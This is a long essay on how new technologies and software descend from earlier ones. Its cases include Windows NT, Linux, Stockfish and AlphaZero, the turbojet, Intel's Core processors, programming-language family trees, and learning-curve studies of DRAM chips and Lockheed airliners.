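Lucovsky himself gives 6 million lines for NT 3.1, so the sizes depend on how one counts. The repair times agree with the law of increasing complexity. The number of developers rose sevenfold between NT 3.1 and Windows 2000, and in Lucovsky's figures each developer introduced twice as many faults a year and each fault took twice as long to fix. These round numbers are probably partly estimates, and they may reflect the size of the team as much as the state of the code.

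Turski's formula greatly underestimates the size of the later releases. If we take the middle of each range, the first three steps give an average *E* of about 118. With that value, the formula predicts 12.4, 13.2 and 13.8 million lines for the three releases after NT 4.0, but the chart shows 29, 40 and 50 million. This test is a little unfair because Lehman counted modules, not lines, and Microsoft merged other teams into the NT group before Windows 2000. But a forecaster in 1996 would not have known about the merger.

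Other researchers got mixed results when they tested the laws on Linux. In 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu examined 96 releases and found that the kernel's growth was accelerating, although the laws predicted a slowdown. Drivers made up more than half of the kernel, and because they hardly depend on one another, developers can add them without understanding the whole. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson later studied 810 versions released over 14 years. They confirmed continuing growth and change, but found that the average function had become simpler, mostly because developers had added many small ones. The laws about change and growth have held up better than those about the pace of growth. None of the laws can be used to predict when developers will abandon a program and start again, although increasing complexity gives them a motive.

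### Chess and Go, where strength can be measured

It's hard to measure how much better a new operating system or browser is than the one before it, but versions of a game-playing program can be compared by having them play each other thousands of times. The usual measure is the Elo rating, in which a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent.

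The chess program Stockfish began in 2008 as a modified copy of Glaurung, an earlier open-source program. Since 2013, volunteers have tested proposed changes by having the altered program play thousands of games against the current one. The maintainers normally accept a change meant to add strength only if it passes a statistical test. Stockfish's rising strength is therefore largely a result of this rule, as it would be for any maker that releases only improvements. Unlike most companies, the project also publishes its many failed attempts.

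In December 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that their program AlphaZero had beaten the chess program Stockfish 8. In 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero used none of Stockfish's code or its hand-written rules for judging positions. It had trained a neural network entirely by playing against itself. Critics objected that each side had exactly one minute per move, which made Stockfish's ability to manage its time useless, and that Stockfish had little memory for its 64 processor threads. AlphaZero also ran on Google's specialised chips. In a longer match published in 2018, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move and more memory for Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its lead was about 52 points, so the better conditions may have roughly halved the gap.

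AlphaZero was developed from programs that played Go. Early versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned from about 30 million positions in games between human players. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used none of that data and started from random play. Its developers also dropped most of their hand-made inputs, but they reused their know-how in combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Both matches allowed two hours of thinking time.

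AlphaGo is an unusually well-documented case of new versions building on old ones. DeepMind rated four successive versions at 3,144, 3,739, 4,858 and 5,185 when they played with five seconds per move, which makes the gains 595, 1,119 and 327 points. The smallest gain came with AlphaGo Zero, which made the most radical change in training by dropping the human data. Most of the total improvement had already come by the previous version, Master, which had nearly the same design but still learned from human games.

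Stockfish's developers kept making small changes. In January 2020 they estimated that Stockfish 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, a gain of nearly 50 points a year. If that estimate was right, Stockfish had overtaken the AlphaZero of 2017. Nobody could test this, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero. The estimate may also have been too high, since matches between similar versions of a program tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

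Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, then adopted a neural network of its own. Yu Nasu had designed this type of network in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. It needs little recalculation after each move, so it runs fast on ordinary processors. In the developers' tests at short time limits, it added roughly 80 to 90 rating points, nearly two years' progress at the earlier rate. Stockfish kept its search code, and the first networks were trained on positions that the old program had evaluated. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. The resulting program's code descends from Glaurung, but its method of evaluation comes from shogi.

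Stockfish won every main final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running computer tournament, from mid-2020 to the end of 2024. It also led the main independent rating lists in 2025. Its usual opponent in the finals was Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers had built by following DeepMind's published description of AlphaZero. Stockfish, which had adopted an outside idea, stayed ahead of Leela, which was built around a neural network from the start. Both kept improving, and the margin between them depends on the hardware and on the openings the organisers choose.

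A new version of a program isn't always built from the previous one, even when the version numbers are consecutive or the name is familiar. The well-known exceptions don't show how often this happens, because people write memoirs and essays about dramatic cases like NT, Copland and Netscape, and hardly anyone writes about routine updates. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to draw releases at random and trace where their code came from. Most would probably be built from the previous version, as a routine Firefox update is.

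## Where does the next generation come from in other technologies?

Engineers can't copy a steam engine as cheaply as a file. Most machines also come without a record of who took what from whom, so historians have had to work out their ancestry from patents, notebooks and surviving examples. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, sort earlier writers into those who see smooth change through frequent small improvements and those who see large steps separated by quiet periods, and call the debate inconclusive. This is partly because some of these writers were mainly discussing whether new technologies descend from earlier ones, and others whether change is continuous, so both sides can be right.

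### Every artefact has antecedents

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argues that inventors always model a new artefact on existing ones, and that stories about heroic inventors leave out these models. One of his examples is the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney built in 1793 to separate cotton fibre from seeds. People in India had long done this with a pair of rollers, which drew the fibre through and held back the seeds. Rollers worked on cotton with smooth seeds but badly on the main American variety, whose seeds cling to the fibre. Whitney put wire teeth on a turning cylinder, and the teeth pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds.

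Whitney told his father that one man could clean ten times as much cotton with his gin as by any other known method. He hoped to make money from the machine, so the figure may be too high, but even a threefold gain would have been large for a machine with such an obvious predecessor.

Basalla's claim that every new object has an antecedent is hard to refute, because an antecedent can be a part, a shape or a principle, and almost any object shares one of these with something older. Even the transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs developed in 1947 with the help of quantum theory, had an antecedent in early radio sets. These detected signals with a fine wire touching a crystal, and the first transistor had two closely spaced metal contacts pressed against a germanium crystal. The vacuum tube, which the transistor replaced, was not its ancestor. A forecaster who accepts Basalla's claim knows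 that the next product will have antecedents but not which ones.

### Parts from other fields

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that every technology is a combination of parts that are themselves technologies, down to simple devices that use a natural effect. Each new technology can become a part in later ones, so the number of possible combinations keeps growing. Engineers who want to replace a product look for a principle that would do the job and assemble whatever it requires, often from fields the old product never drew on.

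James Watt's steam engine fits this account well. It descended from Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, but it needed a much more accurately bored cylinder, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson could supply because he had developed a machine for boring cannon. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gives a case in which the missing part held up a technology for decades. Scientists in the seventeenth century knew that sailors needed a clock unaffected by a ship's motion. The eventual solution was a clock driven by a spring, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s. (Huntsman was himself a clockmaker in search of better steel, so the other field was not very distant.)

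Ayres concludes that technologies progress quickly after a breakthrough, then slow down until engineers overcome the next barrier, such as a weak material, an imprecise tool or a gap in knowledge. He thinks well-informed people can foresee most major opportunities, but not their timing. As evidence he cites simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed documents on 14 February 1876. These inventions show that experts could foresee the last step, but such foresight may be of little help in predicting a date, as with the ship's clock.

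Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea of combination in a computer simulation in 2006. Their program started with one simple logic element and wired elements together at random. It kept any circuit that met a need on a prepared list, or came closer to doing so than any earlier circuit, and could then use that circuit as a part. Some runs produced circuits that added eight-bit numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear. The result supports the view that complex technologies depend on useful intermediate ones, although Arthur and Polak had decided in advance what would count as useful.

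Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda (2025), in *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software*, describe a related model of how programs grow by reuse. A new file considers *m* existing files chosen at random. It links to each with probability *p*, and copies each link that the chosen file already has with probability *q*. If there are *N* files and *L* links, then

d*L*/d*N* = *mp* + *mq*(*L*/*N*)

The first term counts new links and the second counts copied ones. If *mq* is below 1, the average number of links per file settles at *mp*/(1 − *mq*). If *mq* is above 1, the average rises as a power of *N* and the program becomes densely linked. If *mq* is exactly 1, the average rises with the logarithm of *N*, which is roughly what Valverde and colleagues report for real software. The model also reproduces how often small patterns of links occur, without any information about what the files do. Copying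 could therefore explain much of a program's structure, though a statistical match doesn't prove that programmers worked this way.

### The turbojet and the limit that engineers saw coming

People may combine parts into a new technology even while the old one is still improving. The historian Edward Constant examined one such case in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Aircraft with piston engines and propellers were still getting faster in the 1930s when several people set out to replace them.

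Constant's explanation is what he calls a *presumptive anomaly*. This occurs when science indicates that the existing system will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better, before anyone has seen the existing system fail. In the 1920s, aerodynamicists worked out that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than any then in service. The propeller would become the obstacle, because its tips move around as well as forward and so reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does. If the aircraft flies at speed *v* and a propeller of diameter *D* makes *n* turns a second, the tip speed is

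√(*v*² + (π*nD*)²)

On an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second (720 km/h), the tips of a three-metre propeller turning 1,400 times a minute rotate at about 220 metres per second, for a combined speed of 297 metres per second. That is roughly the speed of sound at an altitude of 10,000 metres. Near that speed, drag on the blades rises steeply and more engine power yields little extra thrust. Meanwhile, studies of turbines suggested that a gas turbine could be efficient enough to drive an aircraft with a jet of hot gas and no propeller.

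Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain, Herbert Wagner and Helmut Schelp in Germany each arrived at the turbojet independently. None of the four designed piston engines for a living. Von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939, in an aircraft slower than the fastest propeller plane of that year.

The prediction about propellers turned out to be right. In April 1939 a German pilot set a speed record for piston aircraft of 755 km/h, which stood until 1969, when another piston aircraft beat it by only about 3 per cent. A British jet had reached 975 km/h by November 1945. Anyone who extrapolated from piston aircraft speeds in 1939 would have expected further large gains that never came.

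However, presumptive anomalies are easier to identify in hindsight. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines would be too heavy for aircraft, unaware that one had already flown in Germany. Respectable calculations therefore supported opposite conclusions about the turbojet. The turbojet does not contradict Basalla, because its builders drew on a long tradition of water and steam turbines, and on the compressors that already forced extra air into piston engines.

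### Whose know-how survives

As with Windows NT, the know-how behind a new product may come from outside the company that made the old one. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied this in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), using the histories of minicomputers, cement and airlines up to 1980. They call a major advance *competence-enhancing* if it builds on what existing firms know and *competence-destroying* if it makes that knowledge obsolete. In their data, existing firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing advances and new firms the competence-destroying ones.

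The jet engine shows that one advance can make some firms' existing knowledge more valuable and other firms' less valuable. General Electric built the first American jet engine from Whittle's design, and the jet gave new value to what it had learned from making steam turbines and turbine-driven compressors for piston engines. Wright Aeronautical, one of the two leading American makers of piston aircraft engines, never brought a jet of its own design into wide use. Its main rival, Pratt & Whitney, had much the same background but became a leading jet manufacturer, which suggests that a firm's past competence affects its chances but doesn't determine them.

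Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark identified a less visible way for know-how to lose its value. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), they distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together. An *architectural innovation* keeps the main components but changes their arrangement. Firms find this hard to notice because they have organised their departments and problem-solving habits around the old arrangement.

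The evidence comes from photolithographic aligners, machines that use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Early machines pressed a patterned mask against the wafer, which damaged both. The next generation left a tiny gap between them. This seemingly small change made accuracy depend much more on how the gap-setting mechanism interacted with the rest of the machine. Kasper Instruments, an established maker, added a gap to its existing design and had persistent trouble with it. Kasper's engineers examined a successful rival machine from Canon and judged it a copy of their own. A different company led the market in each of five generations of aligners.

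The Kasper engineers had good evidence for descent but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The machines shared most of their components, as the last two iPhones share much of their design, but a list of shared parts doesn't show how those parts are connected.

### Slow change in the technology, fast change in its use

In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Daniel Levinthal (1998) tried to reconcile gradual and abrupt accounts of progress by drawing on the biological theory of punctuated equilibrium. The theory holds that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts, often after a small population has become isolated in a new environment. The two populations are still nearly identical when they separate. Levinthal argues that the critical event in technology is likewise the application of a technology to a new use, which he calls speciation, rather than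 a transformation of the technology itself.

What happens next depends on the users in the new setting, who may judge the technology by different criteria and have much more money to spend on it. According to *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, a new form of the technology may then emerge, spread to other uses, and even displace the older technology there. Each account of progress is then correct about a different stage, because engineers change the technology little when they move it to the new use, and then a lot in a short time.

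Levinthal's main example is wireless communication, which he follows through four uses. The first was laboratory equipment. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz tested James Clerk Maxwell's theory by producing electromagnetic waves with an electric spark and detecting them across a room. He needed waves he could measure reliably and had no reason to send them far.

The second use was telegraphy. In the mid-1890s Guglielmo Marconi combined two devices that other people had developed: a spark transmitter much like Hertz's and a coherer, a glass tube of metal filings that conducts electricity when radio waves reach it. Shipowners and navies wanted longer range and could pay for it. Marconi patented his system in England in 1896, sent signals 14 kilometres in 1897 and founded a company that year to finance further work. In December 1901 he reported receiving a signal from across the Atlantic, though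 some historians doubt that he did.

The third use was telephony. A spark produces separate bursts of waves, which are good enough for dots and dashes, but a voice needs a continuous wave that the transmitter can vary. Engineers therefore developed new transmitters and, above all, better vacuum tubes. The telephone company AT&T, which had far more money than a wireless start-up, also brought the tubes from wireless into an older market by using them to amplify calls along ordinary wires. Its first line across the United States, opened in 1915, relied on them.

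The fourth use was broadcasting. When Westinghouse opened its station KDKA in Pittsburgh in 1920, it used equipment from wireless telephony. Anyone could listen in on a wireless telephone call, which was a defect for telephony but exactly what broadcasting needed. The new customers were households, and they wanted cheap receivers that were easy to tune. Manufacturers soon had a mass market, and sales paid for rapid improvement.

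Moving a technology to a new use and improving it are harder to separate than Levinthal's scheme suggests. Marconi had already increased the range considerably with a tall aerial and a ground connection before he had any paying customers. Dividing a history into distinct uses is also easier once one knows which of them succeeded. Still, the account explains why a technology's past record can mislead. A forecaster could not have told from Hertz's experiments how fast the range would grow once somebody paid for distance, but could at least have watched for people trying the equipment in a new use, which is usually visible before the improvement comes.

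### Intel's Core processors

Intel's processors of 2006 show the same pattern inside one company. As with Windows, the order of release doesn't show their ancestry.

| Processor | Released | Main market | Design it mainly built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | 1995 | Servers and workstations | New design (P6) |
| Pentium III | 1999 | Desktops and laptops | P6 |
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | Desktops | New design (NetBurst) |
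| Pentium M | 2003 | Laptops | Pentium III |
| Core Duo | January 2006 | Laptops | Pentium M |
| Core 2 Duo | July 2006 | Desktops and laptops | Pentium M and Core Duo |

The Pentium 4's designers aimed for a high clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second. Shorter stages allow a faster clock, so they divided the handling of each instruction into about 20 short stages, and into 31 in a 2004 revision. But a processor has to predict which instructions will come next and discard the work in progress when the prediction is wrong, and having more stages means more work is wasted. Faster clocks also produce more heat. Intel had hoped this line would reach 10 gigahertz, but the Pentium 4 stopped at 3.8, and Intel cancelled its planned successor in 2004.

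Meanwhile, a team in Haifa, Israel, had been designing a processor for laptops, where battery life and heat matter more than clock speed. They reworked the older P6 line to do more with each unit of energy. The Core 2 Duo extended this work. It had 14 stages and could decode four instructions per cycle where the P6 decoded three, and its two cores shared one large cache, a store of frequently used data.

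Engineers did carry some things over from the Pentium 4, including the design of its connection to the rest of the computer. The Core 2 also ran the 64-bit instructions that Intel had added to the Pentium 4 in 2004, but these had come from Intel's competitor AMD. The Core 2 therefore had one main ancestor and several lesser ones, including one from outside Intel.

Intel claimed that the Core 2 performed up to 40 per cent better than its previous best desktop processor and was more energy efficient. Independent reviewers also found a large gain. Yet clock speed fell by about a quarter, to 2.93 gigahertz for the fastest Core 2 at launch. Performance is roughly the work done per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second, so a processor that does 40 per cent more work with a clock a quarter slower must do 1.4/0.75, or nearly 1.9 times, as much per cycle. A forecaster who extended the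 Pentium 4's clock speeds would have missed both the fall in clock speed and the increase in work per cycle that produced the gain.

In Levinthal's terms, the P6 design moved into laptops, developed there under different demands, and returned to desktops when heat became a problem there too. The Pentium M, a laptop chip, was the better evidence about Intel's next desktop processor. Anyone could buy one and test it in 2003, but few people would have named it as the source of the Pentium 4's successor.

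### A family tree of programming languages

Single cases can't show how technologies usually descend from earlier ones, so researchers sometimes build family trees like those used in biology. *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages* (Valverde and Solé, 2015) reconstructs one for programming languages. According to *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (Crafa, 2015), the data cover 347 languages that appeared between 1952 and 2010. For each language, Valverde and Solé used Wikipedia's list of the earlier languages that had influenced its design.

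Most designers borrow from several languages, so the resulting network is tangled. Guido van Rossum drew on ABC, Modula-3 and C, among others, when he designed Python. To turn the network into a tree, the method keeps only the most influential parent of each language and stores the remaining influences as horizontal links in a second graph. The method estimates influence from the similarity of languages' positions in the network, which Valverde and Solé, in *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, compare to the way Amazon recommends products.

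The tree has two large branches of very unequal size. One contains imperative languages, in which a program is a sequence of commands, and the other contains functional languages, which build programs from mathematical functions. This matches what historians of computing already knew, which gives some support to the method. Valverde and Solé also found that new languages appeared in bursts, which they link to new technologies and new groups of users. Crafa's summary of their results describes two bursts, one in the 1950s and 1960s with the rise of structured programming (a disciplined way of organising code) and one in the 1980s with the personal computer.

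The cause of the bursts remains uncertain. Valverde and colleagues suggest that cheap microprocessors may have set off some of the change by opening programming to many more people. But their models can also produce bursts without any outside event. If programmers prefer languages that others already use, improvements can accumulate for years with little effect until they outweigh the advantage of popularity, and then many people switch at once. Forecasters could watch for outside causes, but this kind of build-up would be hard to detect in advance.

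The tree counts languages and their connections, and nobody measured whether the languages of the 1980s were better, so a burst of new languages does not show a discontinuity in performance. The dates and influences depend on what Wikipedia's editors chose to record, which probably favours famous languages.

Borrowing is a more basic difficulty. Trees work fairly well for human languages because linguists build them from about 200 basic words, such as "mother" and "sun", that change slowly and rarely pass between languages. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, which compares the looms and languages of Kra-Dai speakers in Asia, reports that the looms changed in bursts while basic vocabulary changed gradually. Programming languages have no agreed equivalent of this vocabulary. Valverde and colleagues note that borrowing between the imperative and functional families increased after 1972.

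Crafa argues that forcing such a network into a tree can create misleading patterns. Object-oriented programming, which organises a program around units that combine data with operations on them, appears on many branches of the tree. Valverde and Solé read this as convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. Crafa thinks the pattern may result from the choice of a tree, since designers openly combine several styles of programming and a tree gives each language only one parent. C++ and Java, for example, both belong mainly to the imperative family, but C++ in 2011 and Java in 2014 gained ways of passing functions around that functional languages had offered for decades. Someone who looked only at earlier versions of Java would have missed the source of one of its largest changes.

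## How much production experience carries over to the next generation?

Factory know-how passed from one product generation to the next also counts as descent, but it leaves few records, whereas designers of programming languages often write down what they borrowed. Economists therefore look for it in production costs. If the people who made the old product can apply what they learned to the new one, the new one should cost them less from the start than it would cost a newcomer. Studies of memory chips, airliners and electronic components have produced estimates of how much experience carries over that range from none to most of it.

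### The learning curve

Making a product usually gets cheaper with practice. T. P. Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936, and according to Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, his estimates led engineers to expect a fall of 20 per cent in the inputs needed per aircraft with each doubling of cumulative output. The usual formula is

*C* = *AE*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the cost of the next unit, *E* is experience, *A* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. The *learning rate*, the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*), so a *b* of 0.32 gives 20 per cent.

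What people learn depends on the industry. Aircraft workers get faster at tasks they repeat, while chip engineers trace defects and adjust the process. Irwin and Klenow (1994) explain in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that up to 90 per cent of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and under 10 per cent later.

In the simplest version, *E* is the number of units made so far. To test for carry-over, economists add a fraction of the old product's output:

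*E* = *Q*(new) + *ρQ*(old)

If *ρ* is 1, producers learn as much about the new product from making an old unit as from making a new one, and if *ρ* is 0, they learn nothing about it from making an old unit. Economists look for the value of *ρ* that best fits the data.

Suppose a company has made 32 million of its old chip, and a chip costs $10 to make once the company has a million units of experience. At a 20 per cent learning rate, the old chip now costs $3.28. Its successor follows the same curve, starting with either no inherited experience or 8 million units, a quarter of the old chip's total.

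| New chips made (millions) | Unit cost, nothing inherited | Unit cost, 8 million inherited | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $4.93 | 51% |
| 2 | $8.00 | $4.77 | 40% |
| 4 | $6.40 | $4.49 | 30% |
| 8 | $5.12 | $4.10 | 20% |
| 32 | $3.28 | $3.05 | 7% |

Experience carried over from the old chip halves the new chip's cost at first but hardly matters once the new chip has matched the old one's output. Even with this saving, the first new chips cost $5.12, over 50% more than the last old ones. Because most of the saving comes early, economists have only a few observations from which to estimate it.

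### Two kinds of memory chip

In the 1980s the American chip industry and a federal working group argued that experience with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of most computers, lowered the cost of later chips. If so, a country that subsidised one generation might win a lasting lead. Irwin and Klenow tested this with quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM from the 4K chip to the 16M. Each generation typically stored four times as much as the last.

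They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices. In their model each firm chooses how much to produce given its rivals' output, which implies

cost = price × (1 − *s*/1.8)

where *s* is the firm's market share and 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A firm with 18 per cent of the market that sells chips at $10 must therefore have a cost of $9. This is a net cost, because making a chip today also makes future chips cheaper. Firms may reasonably sell a new chip for less than they currently spend on making it.

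The learning rate averaged 20 per cent. Firms learned about three times as much from making a chip themselves as from another firm making one, whether or not the other firm was in the same country. Experience mostly did not carry over from one generation to the next. The table gives Irwin and Klenow's estimates of *ρ*, with the 5-volt version of the 16K chip treated as a separate product.

| New chip | Earlier chip | Estimate of *ρ* | Interpretation |
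|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.36 | Substantial |
| 16K (5-volt) | 16K | −0.0006 | Too small to matter |
| 64K | 16K | 0.31 | Too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
| 256K | 64K | 0.00 | None |
| 1M | 256K | 0.13 | Modest, marginally significant |
| 4M | 1M | 0.00 | Too small to matter |
| 16M | 4M | 0.00 | Too small to matter |

Five of the seven estimates are statistically significant, but three of those are too close to zero to matter in practice, so only two generations show meaningful carry-over. Firms' entry and exit are consistent with this limited carry-over. Seven firms with no experience making DRAMs successfully entered at the 64K generation, while five others left.

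The two positive estimates call for some caution because the data can't separate carry-over from faster learning very well. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for carry-over, the implied learning rate rose from 29 to 44 per cent for the 16K chip and from 18 to 35 per cent for the 1M. A firm that starts with a large stock of experience takes longer to double it, so the model must have a steeper learning curve to explain the same fall in price.

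Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about EPROMs, chips that keep their contents without power and can be erased with ultraviolet light. He found "pervasive" learning between generations and suggested that this could explain why Intel led the market for several generations.

Differences between the products may explain some of the disagreement. Yui Kimura, whom Irwin and Klenow cite, argued that chip-making experience is specific to each device, because each has its own fabrication process and its own photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. More experience should then carry over when successive chips share more of their process. EPROM makers may have changed their process less between generations than DRAM makers did, but this is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the process steps for each pair of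 chips.

The two studies also cover different periods. Gruber's runs from 1976 to 1986, before the 4M and 16M DRAMs reached the market. The DRAM estimates for roughly those years are mixed. One is substantial, one is large but uncertain, and one is zero, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Intel's long lead is fairly weak evidence that production experience carries over between generations. *Product Innovation and Persistence of Leadership* (1990) reports that chip makers' market shares followed a regular pattern over successive generations, and models this as the result of firms' different strategies for when to enter each generation. A firm that always enters early gets a head start in learning each time, even if none of its experience carries over from the previous generation.

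Estimates of learning in the DRAM industry depend heavily on the model. Most DRAM makers sold adjacent generations at the same time, and extra sales of one chip could reduce sales of the other. Siebert (2002) found that allowing for firms with several products lowered the estimated learning effects. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert 2010) used a different model and found that allowing for lost sales raised them, to about 20 per cent. Siebert reasoned that a firm must expect to learn a lot if it expands output even though this reduces sales of its own older chip. The choice of model can probably also change estimates of how much experience carries over to the next generation.

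Experience may help a firm start producing a new generation as well as make it cheaply. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chip makers with experience of the previous process generation were more likely to adopt the next, but found no such link for older generations. This agrees with Irwin and Klenow's assumption that only the last generation's output counts. Another possible explanation is that firms that adopt every new process promptly simply have more money.

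### How Lockheed lost experience

Benkard had a direct record of the labour that went into each unit, which the chip studies lacked. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Hours per aircraft fell until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, and then rose. A standard learning curve with a learning rate of 30 per cent fits the first 112 aircraft well, but a standard curve fits the whole series badly.

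Benkard explained the rise with two additions to the model. Experience fades over time, and only some of it applies to a different variant. The variant was the L-1011-500, introduced in 1978 with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo compartment. With his preferred estimates, experience in month *t* is

*E*(*t*) = 0.96*E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1) + 0.70*r*(*t* − 1)

where *q* is the number of aircraft of the same type completed in the previous month and *r* the number of the other type. Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience from month to month, and therefore about 61 per cent over a year (0.96¹²). Each aircraft of one type was worth 70 per cent of an aircraft of the other. The first -500 consequently needed about 25 per cent more labour than another standard L-1011 would have.

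The main cause of the loss was probably turnover. Airlines' orders fluctuated, and annual output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft. Lockheed laid off workers in bad years and often could not get the same people back. Its union contract also gave senior workers first claim on better jobs, so filling one opening could move up to ten people into work that was new to them.

Benkard considered other explanations. A strike in late 1977 came when output was already low, and it doesn't match the timing of the second peak in hours, in 1980. A model without forgetting, in which making two variants at once costs more, fits almost as closely overall. But it can't explain why hours began to rise before the -500 existed, or why the -500 itself became harder to build for about two years after its introduction. The retention figure of 0.96 barely changes across his specifications, while the carry-over figure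 ranges from 0.70 to 0.79.

Forgetting changes the shape of the learning curve. If a company builds 20 aircraft of one type a year and keeps 96 per cent of its experience each month, its experience eventually levels off at the equivalent of about 42 aircraft, because it loses experience as fast as it gains it. Costs then stop falling, even though production continues. A forecaster using the ordinary formula would expect them to keep falling.

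The 70 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the DRAM estimates, because the -500 was a modified version of an existing airliner and was built in the same plants. Benkard treats 70 per cent as an upper limit on how much experience Lockheed could have carried over to a wholly different aircraft.

Other estimates of forgetting are more extreme. *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry* (Bongers, 2017) cites a study of American Liberty ships in the Second World War, which concluded that a shipyard would keep only 3.2 per cent of its knowledge after a year. A later study traced much of the rise in output per worker at one yard to added equipment and lower quality, so it is unclear how much knowledge from experience there was to lose.

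Bongers' results support Benkard's point about variants. She estimated a learning rate of about 9 per cent for the F-35A fighter and about 14 per cent for two earlier fighters. The F-35A's maker builds it alongside two other versions of the F-35, but three aircraft are too few to establish that the variants caused the difference.

### A factory where overlap helped

Making several generations at the same time can also raise productivity. In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (2013), Egelman, Epple and colleagues studied ten years of weekly data from an American-owned hardware factory in a developing country. The factory made five generations of its main product, all similar in shape and use, and kept producing old generations after introducing new ones. It also made many unrelated products.

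To measure the overlap, Egelman and colleagues squared each generation's share of the main product's output, added the squares and subtracted the total from 1. The index is 0 when the factory makes one generation and 0.5 when it makes two in equal amounts. It rose to 0.75 over the period, and they associate the increase with a 43 per cent gain in productivity, after allowing for the workforce, total experience and the mix of other products.

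Much of the gain seems to have come from carry-over in a new generation's first year. The estimate of *ρ* for that year is about 3, which taken literally means that making an old unit taught more than making a new one. The margin of error includes 1, which is more believable. Egelman and colleagues found no significant carry-over after the first year, and none at any time between the main products and the unrelated ones. As an example of what carried over, managers said engineers had used their experience with early generations to develop quicker testing procedures that also worked for later ones.

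The evidence comes from one factory, and many other things changed while the overlap grew. Controlling for a time trend or the date of new testing equipment didn't change the results, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The factory showed no forgetting either. Its managers were adding workers to meet growing demand, whereas Lockheed repeatedly cut its workforce. Forgetting can also be hard to detect when production is steady, because, as Benkard points out, the same data might fit a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 per cent rate with some.

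The two studies' findings on variety conflict less than they appear to. Benkard compared building two variants with building the same number of aircraft of a single type, while Egelman and colleagues compared periods with more and less overlap between generations. Egelman and colleagues also found that special versions for individual customers *lowered* productivity. Manufacturers often develop airliner variants to win particular orders, so in that respect the variants are more like these special versions than like new generations.

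### Moving a process to another site

Experience can disappear even when the product stays the same. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) studied what happens when chip makers transfer a new process from the site that developed it to a factory. Some of what the engineers have learned applies only to the original equipment and surroundings. Companies did better if they had dedicated development facilities, located them near the factory and installed the same equipment in both. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001) similarly conclude that success depends on reproducing complex routines within the firm.

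Plants can learn from each other even when they are far apart. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who regularly compared the causes of defects in 64K chips at plants in Germany and Vermont, and who reported that both plants improved as a result. This was the company's account of its own work, but it fits Hatch and Mowery's view that learning comes from deliberate effort more than from production volume. Hatch and Mowery also found that a new process drew engineers away from existing ones, which then improved more slowly, so launching a successor can make its predecessor more expensive to produce.

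### Costs are not designs

A longer trend can continue even when a new generation starts over on the learning curve. In the worked example, a successor with no carried-over experience costs three times as much after its first million units as the old chip does at the end. But if it stores four times as much, each bit of memory is already cheaper. Someone who tracked cost per chip would see a sharp setback with every generation, even though cost per bit might be falling steadily.

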